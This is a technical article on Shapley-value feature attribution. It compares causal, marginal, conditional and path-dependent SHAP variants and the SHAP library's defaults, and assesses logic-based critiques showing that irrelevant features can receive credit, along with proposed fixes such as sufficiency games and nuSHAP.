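Causal value functions measure what happens when someone sets a feature, rather than whether the feature is informative. Heskes and colleagues split each marginal contribution in their causal Shapley values into a direct effect, which comes from the new value in the model's input, and an indirect effect, which comes from changes in the other features. An unused feature has no direct effect, so it gets credit only if setting it changes a feature the model uses. Here are the attributions for the two copies and the input (1, 1).

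| What links the copies | Model 10·x1 | Model 10·x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 causes 2 | 5 and 0 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| 2 causes 1 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0 and 5 |
| A hidden common cause | 5 and 0 | 0 and 5 |

With a hidden common cause, the indirect effects vanish and the values equal the marginal ones. In the first row, feature 1 gets 2.5 points in a model that ignores it, because setting it also sets feature 2. So the causal version violates the dummy property when the unused feature causes the used one, but satisfies it when the unused feature is the effect. It also evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs. If feature 1 causes feature 2, setting x2 = 1 may leave x1 at 0, a combination that never occurs in the data.

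*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) develops a closely related method that works with a complete causal graph. In its example, a model predicts salary, and education affects seniority. Learning that an employee has a degree changes our guess about her age, and the conditional version would credit education with that change. But giving someone a degree doesn't change her age, so the causal version leaves age unchanged and credits education with its effect on seniority.

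They prove that any variable that is not a direct or indirect cause of the output gets zero, however strongly it correlates with the inputs. But causes of the inputs remain players even if the model never receives them. If a salary model uses only seniority, education can still get credit, but only from coalitions that leave open a causal path from education to the output. Once seniority is fixed, setting education doesn't change the output.

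Parafita and colleagues use this fact to save computation, since many coalitions must have equal values. In random graphs with up to 20 features and few links, they could skip about 90% of the coalitions. This saves nothing if every variable is a direct input to the model. Like the other causal methods, this one depends on a correct causal graph.

Martin and Haufe move further from the model. Their cc-Shapley values explain the real outcome Y, using

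E[Y | x_i, do(x_S)] − E[Y | do(x_S)]

in place of the usual marginal contribution. One observes feature i but sets the features in S. They prove that a feature gets zero if the causal graph has no open path between it and the outcome, where a path through a common effect counts as closed.

One example is a blood test for diabetes in a patient who has eaten breakfast. Diabetes and carbohydrates both raise blood glucose, but breakfast doesn't affect whether the patient has diabetes. A good predictor still needs breakfast as an input. In this example, a glucose value of 130 implies a 97% probability of diabetes after 30 units of carbohydrate but only 21% after 60, because a large breakfast explains the high reading. For the patient who ate 30 units, the probability is 0.82 above the base rate of 0.15. Conditional Shapley values assign 0.42 of this to glucose and 0.40 to breakfast, while cc-Shapley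 values assign 0.42 to glucose and 0 to breakfast.

Martin and Haufe want to keep readers from concluding that a light breakfast causes diabetes, and giving that feature zero does this. But any accurate model would use the feature, and almost half of the total is missing from the contributions. When a feature is set by intervention in one step and observed in another, the intermediate terms no longer cancel when the contributions are added, so efficiency fails.

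## Which properties the SHAP software preserves

People who compute SHAP values rarely choose a value function deliberately. In the Python library SHAP, the explainer they call (the routine that computes the attributions) and the data they pass to it determine the value function.

| Explainer | Models | How it fills absent features by default |
|---|---|---|
| KernelExplainer | any | with values from a background data set |
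| SamplingExplainer | any | with values from a background data set |
| TreeExplainer, with background data | trees | with values from the background data set |
| TreeExplainer, without background data | trees | by the shares of training cases in each branch |

The background data set is a sample of cases, usually from the training data. Filling in absent features with values from these cases gives the marginal value function, or the baseline value function if the set contains only one case. According to SHAP's page for SamplingExplainer, this explainer assumes independent features and is recommended for large background sets.

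The two TreeExplainer rows differ only in one optional argument. According to SHAP's reference page, the default setting has been "auto" since version 0.47. This uses the marginal version, called "interventional", if there are background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. The default used to be "interventional", and requesting that without background data will raise an error in a future version. An old script that specifies "interventional" could therefore have produced either version's values. shapiq, another Python library, uses the path-dependent version for trees by default.

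### KernelSHAP and sampled coalitions

SHAP's KernelExplainer fits the weighted regression described in the section on efficiency. If it evaluates every coalition, it returns the exact Shapley values of the marginal game for the chosen background data, so features the model doesn't use get exactly zero. The R package kernelshap calculates exact values for up to eight features and combines exact calculation with sampling for more, according to its *Kernel SHAP* page.

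With many features, the software has to work with a sample of the coalitions. The total stays exact, but an unused feature can now get credit. Take the model x1·x2 with an unused third feature, where all inputs are 1 and the background is a single row of zeros. Suppose the sample contains only the coalition of feature 1, that of feature 2, and that of features 1 and 3. The output is 0 for all three, so the regression minimizes

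φ1² + φ2² + (φ1 + φ3)², subject to φ1 + φ2 + φ3 = 1

The solution is 0, ½ and ½, but the correct values are ½, ½ and 0, so feature 3 gets the credit that belongs to feature 1. Nobody would use three coalitions for so small a model, and the error shrinks as the sample grows. But the model may not use a feature that gets a small attribution from sampled KernelSHAP. SHAP's permutation explainer avoids this problem because it averages marginal contributions, and those of an unused feature are zero in every order it draws.

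### Interventional TreeSHAP and the size of the background

For tree models, the interventional method computes the Shapley values of the marginal game without sampling coalitions. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) gives a detailed proof of the algorithm. All four properties hold exactly for the game defined by the background data, but a different background sample defines a different game.

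For the model 10·x1 and the input (1, 1), feature 1's attribution is 10 times the share of background cases with x1 = 0. If each feature is 1 in half of all cases, that share has a standard deviation of 0.05 across random samples of 100 background cases, so the attribution varies around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 1,000 cases, the attribution's standard deviation falls to 0.16. Feature 2 gets zero whichever cases the sample contains.

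The running time grows in proportion to the size of the background, and SHAP's reference page recommends 100 to 1,000 cases. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that avoids this trade-off between speed and background size for CatBoost, a library whose trees use the same split at every node on a level. The algorithm uses the counts stored in the trees to compute the attributions for every leaf in advance, so the whole training set serves as the background.

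The interventional method is also the only one in TreeExplainer that can explain probabilities directly. However, the software's check that the attributions add up runs only for the model's raw output, such as log-odds.

### Path-dependent TreeSHAP, step by step

The path-dependent method needs no background data, because a trained tree stores how many training cases took each branch. To compute v(S), the method starts at the top of the tree and applies these rules:

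1. If a split uses a feature in S, follow the branch that the input takes.
2. If a split uses an absent feature, follow both branches and average their results, weighted by the share of the training cases at that split that took each branch.
3. At a leaf, return the leaf's value.

For an ensemble, the method adds up the results of the trees. A feature that no tree splits on is a null player, so it gets a value of zero.

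The limit of this guarantee appears when a tree splits on a feature that has no effect on its output. Suppose that x1 and x2 agree in 90% of the training cases, and two trees both compute 10·x1. Tree A splits only on x1. Tree B splits on x2 first and then on x1 in both branches, with leaf values of 0 and 10 on each side. For the input (1, 1), the path-dependent method gives

| Tree | v(∅) | v(1) | v(2) | v(12) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
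|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: splits on x1 only | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| B: splits on x2, then x1 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 2 |

In tree B, x2 = 1 leads to a branch where 90% of the training cases have x1 = 1, so v(2) is 9. The two trees return the same output for every input, and both pairs of attributions correctly sum to 5. With background data, TreeExplainer would give feature 2 an attribution of zero in both trees.

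A tree like B can easily occur in a random forest, because each split is usually chosen from a random subset of the features, and the subset at the top may not include x1.

### What the order of the splits does

The running example, 10·x1 + 4·x2 + 6·x1·x2, shows what the method measures when the model uses both features. The features agree in 80% of cases, and the input is (1, 1).

| Method | v(1) | v(2) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
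|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, either tree | 15 | 12 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Exact conditional | 18 | 16.8 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Path-dependent, x1 at the top | 18 | 12 | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Path-dependent, x2 at the top | 15 | 16.8 | 4.4 | 6.2 |

The method uses a known feature's value to weight the branches at splits below that feature, but not at splits above it. If the tree splits on x1 first and only x2 is known, the method averages the two x1 branches equally, even though x1 equals 1 in 80% of the cases with x2 = 1. So v(1) comes from the conditional game and v(2) from the marginal one.

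The last two rows equal the causal Shapley values reported earlier for "1 causes 2" and "2 causes 1". So the order of the splits has the same effect here as a causal assumption, although the training algorithm selected it only to improve predictions. In a forest with equal numbers of both trees, the average attributions would be 6.35 and 4.25, halfway between the interventional and the conditional values.

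Filom and colleagues published an example in which two trees compute the same function but give different features the largest attribution. The function is 2.03 if x2 is negative, 2 if both features are positive, and 1 if only x2 is positive. One tree splits on x2 first and the other on x1 first. For the 27% of the data where only x2 is positive, the path-dependent attributions to x1 and x2 are −0.49 and −0.25 with the first tree, and −0.29 and −0.45 with the second.

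They chose the numbers so that both first splits reduce the prediction error by almost the same amount. A slightly different training sample could therefore produce the other tree. They also show that the path-dependent game generally differs from both the marginal and the conditional game, even with very large data sets.

Implementation invariance requires models that compute the same function to get the same attributions. Of TreeSHAP's two variants, only the interventional one has this property. Sarpong and Commey list TreeSHAP as having it without separating the variants.

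### How far the path-dependent values are from conditional ones

In *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022) measured how accurately the path-dependent method estimates conditional SHAP values. They simulated 10,000 cases with five normally distributed features, each pair correlated at 0.7, and trained a random forest on an outcome that was a linear function of the features. Because they knew the distribution, they could calculate the true conditional values by simulation.

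The error score for each of 1,000 new cases was the sum of five relative errors, each calculated by dividing the absolute error of a feature's attribution by the attribution's true size. The score averaged 3.31 for path-dependent TreeSHAP, or about 66% of the true value per feature, and 0.90, or 18% per feature, for the paper's own Leaf estimator. The Leaf estimator requires known features to fall within the ranges that define a leaf, rather than to match the input's values exactly. On census data with 12 features, it took 64 seconds to produce 1,000 explanations, while TreeSHAP took 3.3 seconds.

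TreeSHAP did well when the features were independent but fell behind other methods as the correlation rose. Independent features provide no information about each other, so it doesn't matter in that case that TreeSHAP ignores evidence about splits higher in the tree. The error of 3.31 is measured against the conditional values, so it doesn't apply to someone who wants the marginal ones.

TreeExplainer also has a faster "approximate" option, which uses a method by Saabas. The method follows the input down the tree and credits each split's feature with the change in the average prediction at that split. For tree B, the average goes from 5 to 9 at the split on x2 and from 9 to 10 at the split on x1, so x2 gets 4 of the 5 points even though it doesn't affect the tree's output.

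The Saabas method considers features only in the order of the tree's splits, so it also loses substitutability. Suppose a tree computes 8·x1·x2, where the two features are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average outputs at the nodes along the path to (1, 1) are 2, 4 and 8. The feature that the tree splits on first gets 4 − 2 = 2 and the other gets 8 − 4 = 4, although both have a Shapley value of 3.

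### Estimating the conditional version properly

None of SHAP's defaults in the first table computes the conditional values that Lundberg and Lee defined. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* compares six classes of methods for this task:

- Independence methods use the marginal distribution instead.
- Empirical methods average over training cases similar to the input.
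- Parametric methods assume a family of distributions, such as the multivariate normal.
- Generative methods train a model to produce realistic values for absent features.
- Separate regression trains a model for each coalition to predict f(x) from the features in it.
- Surrogate regression trains a single model for all coalitions.

In simulations, parametric methods were the most accurate when their assumptions about the distribution were correct or nearly correct. For real data, the study recommends generative methods or separate regressions of the same form as the model they explain. Regression methods take a long time to train but then explain new cases almost instantly. Methods that draw random values for absent features are often quicker to set up but slower to use.

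Real data sets do not come with correct attributions, so the study uses a score that Frye and colleagues proposed. It is the average squared difference between f(x) and the estimated v(S), taken over all coalitions except the empty and the full one. Lower scores are better, but even a perfect estimator would not reach zero:

E[(f(X) − v̂(S))²] = E[(f(X) − v(S))²] + E[(v(S) − v̂(S))²]

Here v̂(S) is the estimate and v(S) is the true conditional value. The first term on the right is what cannot be predicted from S alone. It is the same for every method, so differences between two methods' scores reflect differences in estimation error.

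Separate regression requires 2ⁿ models, which used to rule out large neural networks. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* replaces these models with TabPFN, a network trained on more than 100 million artificial data sets. It takes a training table as part of its input and makes predictions without further training. The study reused the earlier comparison's data sets and predictive models. The model being explained is a smooth model for the abalone and diabetes data, a random forest for the wine data, and a CatBoost ensemble for the census data.

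| Estimator | Abalone | Diabetes | Wine | Census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Generative (variational autoencoder) | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Separate CatBoost models | 1.190 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| Separate TabPFN predictions | 1.136 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

The independence method did worst on the abalone data, where the average correlation is 0.89. TabPFN was the best method on three of the five data sets, counting a second version of the abalone data. On that version it took about 4 minutes, compared with 12 hours for the previous best method, although TabPFN ran on a GPU and the older method on a CPU.

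The study describes TabPFN as only marginally worse where it doesn't score best. This is fair for the census data but not for the wine data, where its score is closer to the independence method's than to the random forests'. A random forest's output changes in jumps, which may be hard for TabPFN to reproduce. Even with TabPFN, explaining 162 people in the census data took about three days, because 14 features form 16,384 coalitions.

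### Methods and properties

In the table below, "exact" means without error for the game the software constructs, and "approximate" means with sampling or estimation error. "If independent" means the property depends on the unused features carrying no information about the used ones.

| Method | Efficiency | Substitutability | Additivity | Dummy property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, all coalitions | exact | exact | exact | exact |
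| KernelSHAP, sampled coalitions | exact | approximate | approximate | approximate |
| Permutation explainer, background data | exact | approximate | approximate | exact |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | exact | exact | exact | exact |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | exact | exact | exact | if independent |
| Saabas method | exact | not guaranteed | exact | if independent |
| Conditional estimators | exact | approximate | approximate | if independent |

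For the path-dependent and Saabas methods, additivity means that combining two ensembles without changing their trees gives attributions equal to the sum of the originals. Conditional estimators that sample values for absent features can be exactly additive if they use the same samples for both models. Those that train new regressions for each model generally aren't exactly additive.

The "if independent" entries hold only approximately in practice. Even when two features are independent, their values in a finite training set are slightly related by chance, which can give an unused feature a small attribution. The path-dependent and Saabas methods give an unused feature exactly zero only if no tree splits on it.

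An exact entry under substitutability does not guarantee that features with the same role in the model get equal SHAP values. Suppose a tree computes 5·x1 + 5·x2 for the input (1, 1), and the two features agree in 80% of cases. The features have the same role, value and distribution. If the tree splits on x1 first, the path-dependent game has v(1) = 9 and v(2) = 7.5, so the features get 3.25 and 1.75. The axiom still holds because the split order prevents the features from being substitutes in the game.

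### What to report with SHAP values

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. Applied to SHAP, it asks for the following information:

- the model and the output explained, such as a probability or log-odds
- what counts as a feature, and whether the study grouped or rescaled attributions before showing them
- the reference input or background data, including the number of cases
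- the value function
- how the software handled coalitions, with the sample size, random seed and estimated error if it sampled them
- which axioms hold under these choices
- a test of whether the attributions change when someone randomizes the model's parameters
- a measure of how well the attributions match the model's behavior, and one of how stable they are
- known problems that apply, such as correlated features

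The second item matters when a category such as occupation enters the model as several yes-or-no columns. Amoukou and colleagues show that the conditional attributions of these columns generally do not add up to the category's attribution as a single feature. In their example, the sum often had the wrong sign. Stating the SHAP library version and the explainer's settings is also useful, because the default for trees has changed.

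The checklist's worked example is a gradient-boosted model that predicts loan default from 14 features. The example report lists interventional TreeSHAP, a background of 1,000 training cases, and a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio. It also states that the computation is exact and has no sampling error. That is true for those 1,000 cases, but a different 1,000 would give somewhat different attributions. Repeating the calculation with a second background sample would show how large the difference is.

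## Features the model uses that do not matter for this prediction

The dummy property covers only features that never affect the model's output, but a feature can affect some predictions and not others. For example, the model f = x1 OR x2 returns 1 if at least one of its two features equals 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 0), the output is 1 whatever the value of x2, because x1 = 1. The model still uses x2, which decides the output whenever x1 = 0.

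Logic-based explainability, which applies formal logic to machine-learning models, has a stricter requirement, under which x2 should get zero for this prediction. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, define when a feature matters. A coalition S is sufficient if fixing the values of its features guarantees the prediction:

f(x′) = f(x) for every possible input x′ that agrees with x on S

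An abductive explanation is a sufficient coalition that stops being sufficient if you remove any feature from it. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

| Input | Output | Abductive explanations | Irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | {1} | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | {2} | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | {1} and {2} | none |
| (0, 0) | 0 | {1, 2} | none |

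Changing one feature at a time can miss relevant features. For the input (1, 1), changing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, even though both are relevant.

A method that assigns zero to irrelevant features has the dummy property, because a feature the model never uses is irrelevant to every prediction. A feature the model does use is relevant to at least two predictions, because there are two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different outputs. Fixing all the other features guarantees neither output, so every sufficient coalition for either input includes that feature.

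### Credit for the irrelevant feature

Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. For the input (1, 0), the game is

- v(∅) = 0.75
- v(1) = 1
- v(2) = 0.5
- v(12) = 1

φ1 = ½·(1 − 0.75) + ½·(1 − 0.5) = 0.375

φ2 = ½·(0.5 − 0.75) + ½·(1 − 1) = −0.125

The irrelevant feature gets −0.125. Switching from the conditional to the marginal value function doesn't change this, because the two coincide when the features are independent. The baseline version gives x2 zero against three of the four references, but −0.5 against (0, 1). The output is 1 at that reference, and changing x2 to 0 first drops the output to 0 until x1 changes to 1. Averaging over the four references gives −0.125 again.

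An irrelevant feature can even get the largest attribution in absolute value. Suppose a lender approves applicants who pass three checks, and also anyone who has a guarantor. All four features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. One applicant passes all three checks but has no guarantor. Passing the checks guarantees approval, and the three checks form the only abductive explanation, so the guarantor feature is irrelevant. Yet each check gets a SHAP value of 0.234, while the missing guarantor gets −0.266. With ten checks, the gap is much larger, at 0.09 for each check and −0.41 for the guarantor.

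The relevant feature can get nothing at all. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) describes a model with two independent binary features that returns 1 whenever x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, it returns 1 − 6α for x2 = 0 and 1 + 2α for x2 = 1, where α is any number other than zero. For the input (1, 1), v(∅) = 1 − α, v(1) = 1, v(2) = 1 + α and v(12) = 1, so

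φ1 = ½·α + ½·(−α) = 0

φ2 = ½·2α + ½·0 = α

With α = 100, the prediction is 1 and the average is −99. Feature 2 gets the entire difference of 100, although x1 = 1 alone guarantees the prediction.

These results come from the model's outputs for quite different inputs. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) compares two decision trees that both return 1 if x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, they return 0 unless x3 = 1. Then the first returns 4 or 7, depending on x2, and the second returns 2 or 3. x3 can be 0, 1 or 2, and the input being explained is (1, 1, 2).

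| Leaf values that differ | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 7 | 0 | 0.083 | −0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.278 | 0.028 | −0.222 |

Feature 1 is the only relevant feature in both trees. The trees differ only in leaves that apply to inputs with x1 = 0 and x3 = 1, and the input being explained has different values for both features. Changing the values of those leaves still moves feature 1 from first to last in the SHAP ranking.

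### How common is this?

One could dismiss the first tree as artificial, because averaging 0, 1, 4 and 7 makes little sense if they are the names of classes. Boolean classifiers avoid this objection. Their features and output are all 0 or 1, so the average output is the probability of a 1. Marques-Silva reports checking all 65,536 Boolean functions of four features, for every input, with credit measured by absolute value.

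| What happens for at least one input | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets nonzero credit | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature gets more credit than a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature gets more credit than every other feature | 1.90% |

These percentages make the more serious failures look more frequent than they are, because a function is counted if just one of its 16 inputs is bad. An irrelevant feature ranks first in 1,248 functions, but for only 1,664 of the 1,048,576 predictions, or 0.16%. Marques-Silva counts 105,184 cases of an irrelevant feature outranking a relevant one, so this affects at most about a tenth of the predictions. Most of these functions are also arbitrary lists of zeros and ones that nobody would train a model to compute. But the 1,248 include the guarantor rule, which is the sort of rule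 a lender might use.

Létoffé and colleagues prove that for any number of features from four upward, some Boolean classifier gives an irrelevant feature the largest attribution for some input. They also extend the problem to regression models, where two predictions count as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance δ. One might hope that smooth models are safe, so they construct an example that is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Both features are independent and uniform between 0 and 2. For positive α, the model can be written as x1 + c·(x1 − 1), where c depends on the region:

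| Region | c |
|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 | 0 |
| x1 ≥ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 | 4α |
| x1 ≥ 1 and x2 ≥ 1 | 4α·(2 − x2) |
| x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ 1 | 28α·(x2 − 1) |

When x1 = 1, the term with c disappears and the output is 1 for every x2. For the input (1, 1), the four coalition values are again 1 − α, 1, 1 + α and 1, so feature 1 gets 0 and feature 2, which is irrelevant, gets α. Lipschitz continuity limits how much the output can differ between neighboring inputs, but v(S) averages over the whole range of the absent features. Létoffé and colleagues report similar examples for infinitely differentiable models.

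### Keeping the Shapley value and changing the game

*Towards trustable SHAP scores*, a 2024 paper by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, blames the value function rather than the Shapley formula. It proposes the game

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

A feature's attribution is then the probability that, when features are added in a random order, adding it makes the coalition sufficient. Political scientists measure voting power the same way with the Shapley–Shubik index, which credits a voter for turning a losing coalition into a winning one.

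In this game, a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant, whereas a relevant feature can have a SHAP value of zero. If adding feature i makes S sufficient, then S ∪ {i} contains an abductive explanation, which must include i because S was not sufficient without it. So an irrelevant feature never contributes. A relevant feature contributes 1 when it completes one of its abductive explanations, and no contribution is negative, so its value is positive.

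For x1 OR x2 at (1, 0), the attributions become 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. The lender's three checks get 1/3 each, and the guarantor gets zero. In both decision trees, feature 1 gets all of the attribution. The value function needs no probabilities and works with classes that have no numerical meaning.

The new game satisfies all four of Shapley's axioms, but some of their benefits do not carry over to the model. The attributions always sum to 1, so they no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. They are never negative, so an applicant can't use them to see which features counted against her. The attributions for a sum of two models also need not equal the sum of the attributions for each model. With binary features, the input (1, 1) and δ = 0, the attributions are 1 and 0 for 10·x1, 0 and 1 for 4·x2, but ½ and ½ for the sum of the two models.

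In regression, the result also depends on the tolerance. The running example, 10·x1 + 4·x2 + 6·x1·x2, predicts 20 for the input (1, 1), 10 for (1, 0), 4 for (0, 1) and 0 for (0, 0).

| Tolerance δ | Abductive explanations | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 10 | {1, 2} | ½ | ½ |
| 10 to just below 16 | {1} | 1 | 0 |
| 16 to just below 20 | {1} and {2} | ½ | ½ |

As the tolerance δ grows, feature 2 goes from relevant to irrelevant and back, so anyone who uses this method for regression should report δ.

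Létoffé and colleagues also propose a milder change, which sets v(S) to the probability that the prediction stays the same when only the features in S are fixed. Their tool sSHAP does this by running SHAP on a model that returns 1 if the prediction matches the one being explained and 0 otherwise. They tested it on all 112 inputs of six small decision trees from their earlier counterexamples. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and sSHAP did so for none. But when a Boolean model predicts 1, the new model is identical to the original, so sSHAP would still give x2 an attribution of −0.125 in the OR example.

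### nuSHAP

Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing exact attributions from the sufficiency game is NP-hard, even for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP values have a fast exact algorithm. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) therefore introduced nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the attributions from random orders of arrival. It draws enough orders that an estimate is within a chosen error of the exact value with a chosen probability. In the published tests, the error was set to 0.0015 and the probability to 98.5%.

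Each order requires many checks of whether a coalition is sufficient, and for a complex model even one check over all possible inputs can take too long. nuSHAP instead checks a sample of inputs, such as the training data. A coalition passes if every case in the sample that matches the input on the coalition's features also has the same prediction. The time for one check grows in proportion to the number of cases times the number of features. According to the 2025 paper, the result is accurate for the sample but not necessarily for the model.

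This shortcut can give credit to features that the model ignores. In an example from Marques-Silva, the input is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the sample has seven cases. The prediction is 0 for 0000, 0010, 0011 and 0110, and 1 for 1000, 1100 and 1111. Fixing x1 = 1 is sufficient in this sample, but so is fixing x2 = x4 = 1, because only the input itself has both values. The exact attributions for this sample are 2/3, 1/6, 0 and 1/6, so features 2 and 4 get credit even though all seven predictions fit the model f = x1, which uses neither. Exact matching on sparse data caused the same problem for conditional SHAP values, and the same remedy is available here because nuSHAP's definitions allow close values to count as equal.

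The argument about two copies also applies to the new game. Suppose the model is 10·x1, and x1 and x2 always agree in the data. Checking sufficiency over all conceivable inputs gives x1 an attribution of 1 and x2 an attribution of 0, but this relies on inputs that never occur. If we check only real cases, either feature is sufficient, so each gets ½. This violates the dummy property, because x2 gets credit even though the model ignores it.

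The tests compared nuSHAP with SHAP on 11 data sets, using 50 predictions from each tabular data set and 20 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They measured how well the top five features agreed using rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the first few features. When SHAP's features were ranked by absolute value, the average overlap was below 0.45 on eight data sets, including MNIST, where it was zero. On the other three it was 0.50, 0.69 and 0.84. Létoffé and colleagues see essentially no correlation in these results, which is too strong for the last three, although rankings of only four or six features will almost always overlap somewhat.

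nuSHAP was faster on six of the 11 data sets. It took 49 seconds per prediction on MNIST, compared with 281 for SHAP, but 1.5 seconds on the small iris data set, where SHAP took almost no time. Since nuSHAP reused the inputs that SHAP had generated, these figures don't show how long it would need on its own. In July 2026, Marques-Silva still described it as a prototype.

The two tools compute Shapley values of different games, so they would often disagree even if both were exact. The low overlap therefore doesn't prove, as he claims, that SHAP's results are of very poor quality. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) separately argues that SHAP's estimates also fail to match the exact values they are meant to approximate, or even their order. That would be an error by SHAP's own standard, and changing the game would not be the only way to fix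 it.

### Departure from the average, or a guarantee

A defender of SHAP can reply that its values measure a departure from the average prediction and were never meant to identify what guarantees an output. In the OR example, someone who knows neither input expects 0.75, and learning that x2 = 0 lowers this to 0.5. The value of −0.125 reflects this drop, which occurs only when x1 is not yet known. The lender approves 56% of all applicants but only 12.5% of those without a guarantor, so the missing guarantor was a disadvantage, which this applicant overcame by passing every check.

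This reply seems right about what SHAP values mean. A feature that is irrelevant to a prediction can still change the model's expected output while the features that determine the prediction are unknown. When it does, it is not a null player, so its nonzero value violates none of Shapley's axioms.

The reply works less well as a defense of how people describe SHAP values. Marques-Silva quotes a 2010 paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who used Shapley values to explain classifiers before SHAP existed, say that any feature with no influence on the prediction will get a contribution of zero. Most readers would take that to include the guarantor. A chart with the missing guarantor at the top suggests that not having one put the approval in doubt, or that getting one would help, but a guarantor would change nothing for this applicant.

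Requiring a guarantee is also a demanding standard. Suppose a website is online if its power is on and at least one of ten servers works. Right now the power is on, but only server 1 works. Knowing that the power is on does not guarantee that the site is online, even though it would be online in 1,023 of the 1,024 possible states of the servers. The sufficiency game gives power and server 1 half the credit each. If all 11 features are independent and equally likely to be on or off, SHAP gives them 0.49 and 0.09. The equal split suits an engineer who wants to know what is keeping the site up right now, while the SHAP values suit one who wants to know why this site is online when about half of such sites are not.

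Létoffé and colleagues argue that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. This recommendation is reasonable for studies that treated a high SHAP value as proof that an individual prediction depended on the feature, or a zero as proof that it did not. It goes too far for studies that used SHAP to compare predictions with an average, because the counterexamples show no error in that comparison.
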